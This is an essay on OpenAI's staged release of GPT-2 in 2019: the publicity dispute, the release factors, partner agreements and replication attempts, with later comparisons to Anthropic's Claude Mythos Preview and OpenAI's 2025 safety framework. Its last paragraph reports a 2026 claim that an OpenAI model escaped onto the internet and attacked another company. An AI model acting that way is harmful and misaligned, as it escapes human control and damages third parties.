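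Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Gardner thought OpenAI had deliberately exaggerated the story. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. OpenAI's representatives replied that they were not completely sure GPT-2 was safe, but had not meant to suggest it was known to be dangerous. They also said they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. Clark tweeted the day after the announcement that part of the idea was "to have this conversation so we can figure out better approaches". The open questions he listed included how to assess a risk that depends on what a model turns out to be capable of, and who should assess it.

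The reply is consistent with OpenAI's post, but it also helps explain why the message was misunderstood. As The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI had combined a story about one model with a story about the ethics of releasing models in general. Journalists naturally connected the two and reported that this model was the danger.

Outsiders can't settle what OpenAI's motive was. Lowe noted that OpenAI had sought press coverage, as other laboratories do, and that publicity probably brings a non-profit more donations. He believed that OpenAI cared about the social impact of its work, but he based this largely on knowing many of the people there. The documents from 2018 are better evidence. They show that OpenAI's staff were already discussing whether to publish less for safety reasons a year before the announcement, so they did not invent the concern to promote GPT-2. They could still have wanted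 publicity, and OpenAI used the post to advertise for staff.

OpenAI's change of corporate form in March 2019 adds to the suspicion but doesn't prove much. According to The Fletcher School, part of Tufts University, Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in the new company. OpenAI's leaders were presumably already planning the change in February, when publicity would have been useful to them. But if they had withheld GPT-2 to keep a valuable product from competitors, they probably wouldn't have given the full model away in November, eight months after setting up the company. No public evidence seems to link the restructuring to the release decision.

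### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute resumed in 2026 with some of the same people. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 post, had left OpenAI and helped found the AI company Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company decided not to make it generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them.

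On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to approved users.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, thought the public had fallen twice for the same trick, which he called "Scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the April announcement, and that two months later the company "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who could pay. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the June release came just over a week after Anthropic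 confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market.

The Decoder argued that this time there was real evidence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account published on the day of the April announcement, reports that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running it. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and concluded that the model was a step up from earlier ones, according to the text reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

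Marcus is right about the order of events, but a developer who sincerely withheld a model until it had safeguards would also restrict it first and release it later. It is more useful to compare what changed between the restriction and the release. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and in June it released a model with safeguards that it considered good enough. OpenAI added no safeguards to GPT-2. It changed its estimate of the risk and in November released the same weights it had withheld in February. OpenAI could not have taken back those weights, whereas Anthropic kept its models on servers it controlled, so it could withdraw them, and it did suspend both new models for a time after launch.

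EFF's objection to "responsible disclosure" is also much weaker for Mythos Preview. Software vendors can fix the flaws the model finds, so giving them a head start has a clear purpose. In 2019 OpenAI could not name anyone who would use the delay in this way.

The evidence about Mythos Preview's abilities doesn't rule out that Anthropic also wanted publicity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but that he expected the caution to be justified in this case.

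## Deciding when to release more: the May 2019 model

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy publicly in six months, but in May 2019 it added an interim update to the February post announcing two policies, staged release and partnership-based sharing. Staged release meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage for people to study the model, discuss it and see the effects of its release. Partnership-based sharing meant giving unreleased models to chosen outside researchers.

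OpenAI published the 355M model straight away and shared the 774M and 1.5B models with partners working on AI and security, but still gave no dates for publishing those two. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, notes that the February policy had looked like a partial release, whereas people now knew that OpenAI was releasing the models in stages. Someone who expects the weights in a few months has less reason to train a copy.

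OpenAI also published about 250,000 texts from each of the four GPT-2 models at each of two settings (with and without a limit on word choice), around two million in all. Together with a sample of WebText, these let anyone compare machine writing with human writing and train a detector, even for the two models they couldn't run. But people couldn't fine-tune those two models or choose how their texts began, and a propagandist would want to do both.

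### The seven factors

OpenAI listed seven considerations as "some of the factors" in its decision to release the 355M model. It didn't discuss them one by one, but its public comments on each appear in the rest of the update and in the February post.

| Factor | What OpenAI had said by May |
|---|---|
| How easily various users can get coherent text from each model size | 355M was better than 124M but worse than the full model |
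| The role of people in producing the text | Nothing specific to 355M; in February, a good sample had taken a few tries |
| Likelihood and timing of replication by others | Many groups could already train a system of similar ability |
| Evidence of use, and experts' inferences about hidden use | There were many positive uses of 124M; nothing about misuse |
| Proofs of concept | Only the Amazon review generator from February |
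| Demand for beneficial uses | OpenAI hoped that 355M would bring more benefits than 124M |
| Input from stakeholders and experts | No names, and no account of what they advised |

Replication is the only factor that OpenAI explicitly tied to the decision. OpenAI accepted that the 355M model carried a higher risk of misuse than the 124M model, though a "substantially lower" one than the full model, and argued that many others could build something similar anyway. This is plausible, since Google had already published BERT, which had about 345 million parameters. But BERT was much weaker at writing text, so a model of the same size wasn't necessarily as useful to a spammer. Groups that could train a model also won't necessarily do so, and most people who might misuse GPT-2 would download a model but never train one themselves.

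OpenAI didn't weight the factors or set thresholds for them. It didn't say, for example, how many groups must be able to build a model before withholding it becomes pointless, or how much misuse, if any, strong demand from honest users would make up for. A reader could therefore accept every fact in the table and still conclude that OpenAI should have waited. Outsiders could check OpenAI's facts, but they couldn't check its reasoning or tell what finding would have made it withhold the 355M model.

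OpenAI could have named an event that would make it stop releasing larger models, such as the discovery of a working spam tool, though precise numerical thresholds would have been hard to defend when nobody had measured the risks. It promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions" after six months. By November, Solaiman and colleagues were reporting that they had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and that principled ways of doing so were urgently needed.

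### What a smaller model can show about a larger one

Staged release depends on people learning something about the next model from the previous one. This was possible to some extent with GPT-2, because the models shared a design and a training text and so tended to have the same faults. Solaiman and colleagues gave the 774M and 1.5B models the same openings, such as "The criminal was", and sorted at least 100 continuations of each. They found no statistically significant difference between the two models in bias about gender, race or religion. But when the opening was a sentence in Bengali, the full model produced Bengali and related languages more often than the 774M model did, although much of its Bengali was only strings of characters.

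Detectors trained on text from small models did not work well on text from large ones. In one of OpenAI's tests, a detector trained on the 124M model's text was about 99% accurate on that model's output but only about 79% accurate on the full model's. A detector trained on the full model's text was 96 to 97% accurate on both. A website that had built its defences using only the public model from February would have been badly prepared for the full one. The text collection published in May largely solved this problem because it included the larger models' output.

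Misuse is harder to extrapolate because it may start only once a model is good enough to be profitable. Suppose a spammer makes money only if he reads no more than five texts for each one he posts. A model that writes one usable text in ten is worthless to him, but one that writes one in four is profitable. If he ignores the first model for three months, roughly the gap OpenAI left between stages, that is weak evidence of what he will do with the second. Three months is also not long for someone to build a tool, let alone for anyone else to notice it.

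The best evidence about the full model therefore came from partners who studied it directly. The public releases could show how people used GPT-2 when nobody had asked them to study it. Around the time of the May release, for example, Adam King launched TalkToTransformer.com, where people could try the new model without installing anything. Ease of use, one of OpenAI's seven factors, depended partly on what members of the public built after a release.

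### Whether withholding bought time

OpenAI had justified the February decision partly by saying that it would initially limit who had such a model. Whether it could do so depended on what other laboratories did. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that staff had been alarmed by a January 2019 Google blog post, which gave "generating realistic, long articles" as a possible use of a related model. They expected Google to release its work in the usual way and wanted to shape the discussion before that happened.

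In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full model and would publish it on 1 July. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes training the model for about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips, which he said was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Google provided the computing power for free, and he estimated his own costs at €600 to €800.

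Leahy asked people to tell him if he was wrong. Clark, Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI spent an hour talking to him but didn't convince him to keep the model private. He changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Leahy came to think that GPT-2 itself mattered less than getting researchers used to respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. About a week after his announcement, he said he would not release the model.

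The copy then turned out to be poor. In his *Addendum*, Leahy compared the two models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the right words, on average, a one-in-ten probability. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's copy scored 109.47. The record before GPT-2 was 99. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the 124M model. He thought he could fix the problems, but held the model back partly because others might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one.

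This episode supports OpenAI in one respect, because details missing from the paper kept Leahy from matching GPT-2 even though he had at least as much computing power as OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that researchers would show restraint, because the model he gave up would have been of little use to anybody and the result depended on his willingness to listen.

Grover, the detector that Middlebury tried on its extremist texts, was also a GPT-2-style model that wrote news articles. Its team also staged the release. Rowan Zellers, who worked on it, explained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the team had published the code and the smaller models, and had given the largest one to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. But he argued that withholding such models could make the threat worse. Grover could recognise its own articles with 92 to 97% accuracy, so a good generator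 was also a good detector. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could train a bigger one.

OpenAI agreed that releasing generators had benefits, but pointed out that it also enables misuse and that no detector is perfect. Its November experiments weakened part of Zellers's argument, because detectors that OpenAI built on RoBERTa consistently beat detectors built on GPT-2 models of equivalent capacity. Defenders did need plenty of the generator's output to train on, but OpenAI had published that in May without the weights. Zellers's argument was stronger for fine-tuned versions, because nobody can study how well a detector works on those unless somebody can fine-tune the model.

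Grover's public code soon helped others to copy GPT-2. In August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774M model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own 1.5B model. *OpenGPT-2* presented it as the work of two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from Reddit links and got perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. This matches Howard's basic estimate from February. They had tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about technical details, without success.

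AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown copy as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That is true, but the Brown copy used free computing from Google, which a bad actor might have found harder to get.

In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It didn't name them or say how good their models were, and Leahy's first announcement shows how loosely people can use "replicated". OpenAI also knew that the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's full model.

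Withholding the full model delayed public access to an equivalent by about six months. It did much less to stop well-funded organisations, as critics had predicted in February. The delay was useful only if people used the time. Researchers used it to test readers and detectors, and OpenAI used it to work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits. But OpenAI lost about three months by not sharing the larger models with partners until May.

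In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said the staged release wasn't particularly useful here because the work was "very easily replicable", though it might set a precedent for later projects. Her claim about replication seems too strong for June, when Leahy failed to match GPT-2, but about right for August, when Grover's code was available. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Cohen thought withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

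### How partner access worked

Besides Cornell and Middlebury, OpenAI eventually partnered with the University of Oregon, which was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin, which studied how fine-tuning affects detection. The four research partners either received the model under a non-commercial legal agreement or used it through a secure interface, and some may have done both.

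The agreement restricted partners to uses OpenAI had approved. They had to report on their research every four weeks and couldn't pass the model on. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. Publishing required OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Partners' liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was very limited.

OpenAI's right to block publication is awkward when the research is about whether its own model is dangerous. Limiting that right to safety grounds helps, but OpenAI would have decided what counted as a safety ground. There seems to be no public sign that OpenAI blocked anything, and it quoted findings that made the model look risky.

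Solaiman and colleagues reported "extensive negotiation" with prospective partners. They also thanked people who had discussed the idea "regardless of whether we ended up partnering", which suggests that some talks did not lead to partnerships. They published a template agreement but concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. They also proposed vetting researchers once for access to several models, as happens with genetic data. Grover's makers reached far more teams by accepting applications, but Zellers found that checking every applicant took a lot of time, and he disliked having made up the rules without anyone else's input. Sharing a model with more teams also raises the risk of a leak. Shevlane judges that OpenAI put limiting the model's spread ahead of researchers' access when the two conflicted.

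### The releases of August and November

OpenAI released 774M in August after finding useful applications, such as programs that complete code or correct grammar, and no misuse in its monitoring. But it wrote that the results on how convincing machine-written news was made it "generally more cautious", and it considered detection an unsolved problem. It planned to publish the full model within a few months and set no firm condition for stopping, though it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of 774M could change the plan.

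In November the partners' results suggested that the full model was only slightly more convincing than 774M, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other organisations had released larger models since August. OpenAI also wanted to give the field a test case of a completed staged release, though this had no bearing on whether the model was safe. OpenAI could still only partly observe replication, the factor it had relied on most openly in May. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", because laboratories usually keep unpublished work private and it was often unclear whom to ask.

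### The dispute of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI gave a new explanation for its caution in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, a developer can only practise for it by treating weak systems as though they were much more powerful, which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and favoured "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it and applying the lessons to the next one.

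The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes an earlier wording in which OpenAI called this level of caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". The current wording, "outsized caution", means much the same.

Miles Brundage, who had helped write both the February post and the May update and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he argued that the GPT-2 release had "foreshadowed" iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the models in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of this assumed that AGI would arrive suddenly. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but didn't think this made it a responsible choice given what people knew in 2019. He also worried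 that OpenAI's new account would lead it to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back.

The 2019 texts mostly support Brundage. The February post does not mention AGI or a sudden jump. OpenAI wrote that its safety concerns "may grow over time", which sounds more like gradual progress, and the May definition of staged release is close to iterative deployment. But "foreshadowed" fits May better than February, because in February OpenAI had not committed to any further release.

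OpenAI was right that its handling of GPT-2 was partly practice. Clark said in August 2019 that a field trying to build AGI would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the decision was partly "a symbolic thing", but explained that progress was rapid and would get faster, so the field had to start changing its norms before they really mattered. Someone can believe that without expecting a sudden jump. The same person also described real worry inside OpenAI about GPT-2's samples, so practice was not the only motive.

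thezvi defended the 2019 decision on the grounds that iterative deployment lets a developer test a theory "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". That works for a hosted model but not for published weights. The other difference is that people who use a hosted model are testing the model itself, while staged release relied on smaller versions to stand in for the full one. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's future systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the complaint is that OpenAI had not made clear what it meant by "continuous" progress.

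Some of the 2019 methods are still in use. OpenAI's 2025 post lists limiting a model to trusted users as an option for risky systems, and Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI did not make it normal practice to release the weights of one model family from smallest to largest. In April 2025 its chief operating officer described a planned open language model as "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

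The argument from replication later appeared in a stronger form in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous abilities. The framework had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but according to Fortune (2025), a revision in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had used other groups' abilities to justify releasing a model it thought was fairly low-risk.

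The framework also has named risk levels, which the seven factors lacked, but people still disagree about how to apply the levels. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports a July 2026 dispute over whether an OpenAI model had reached the "Critical" level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the model had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He argued that if that didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Another commentator thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.
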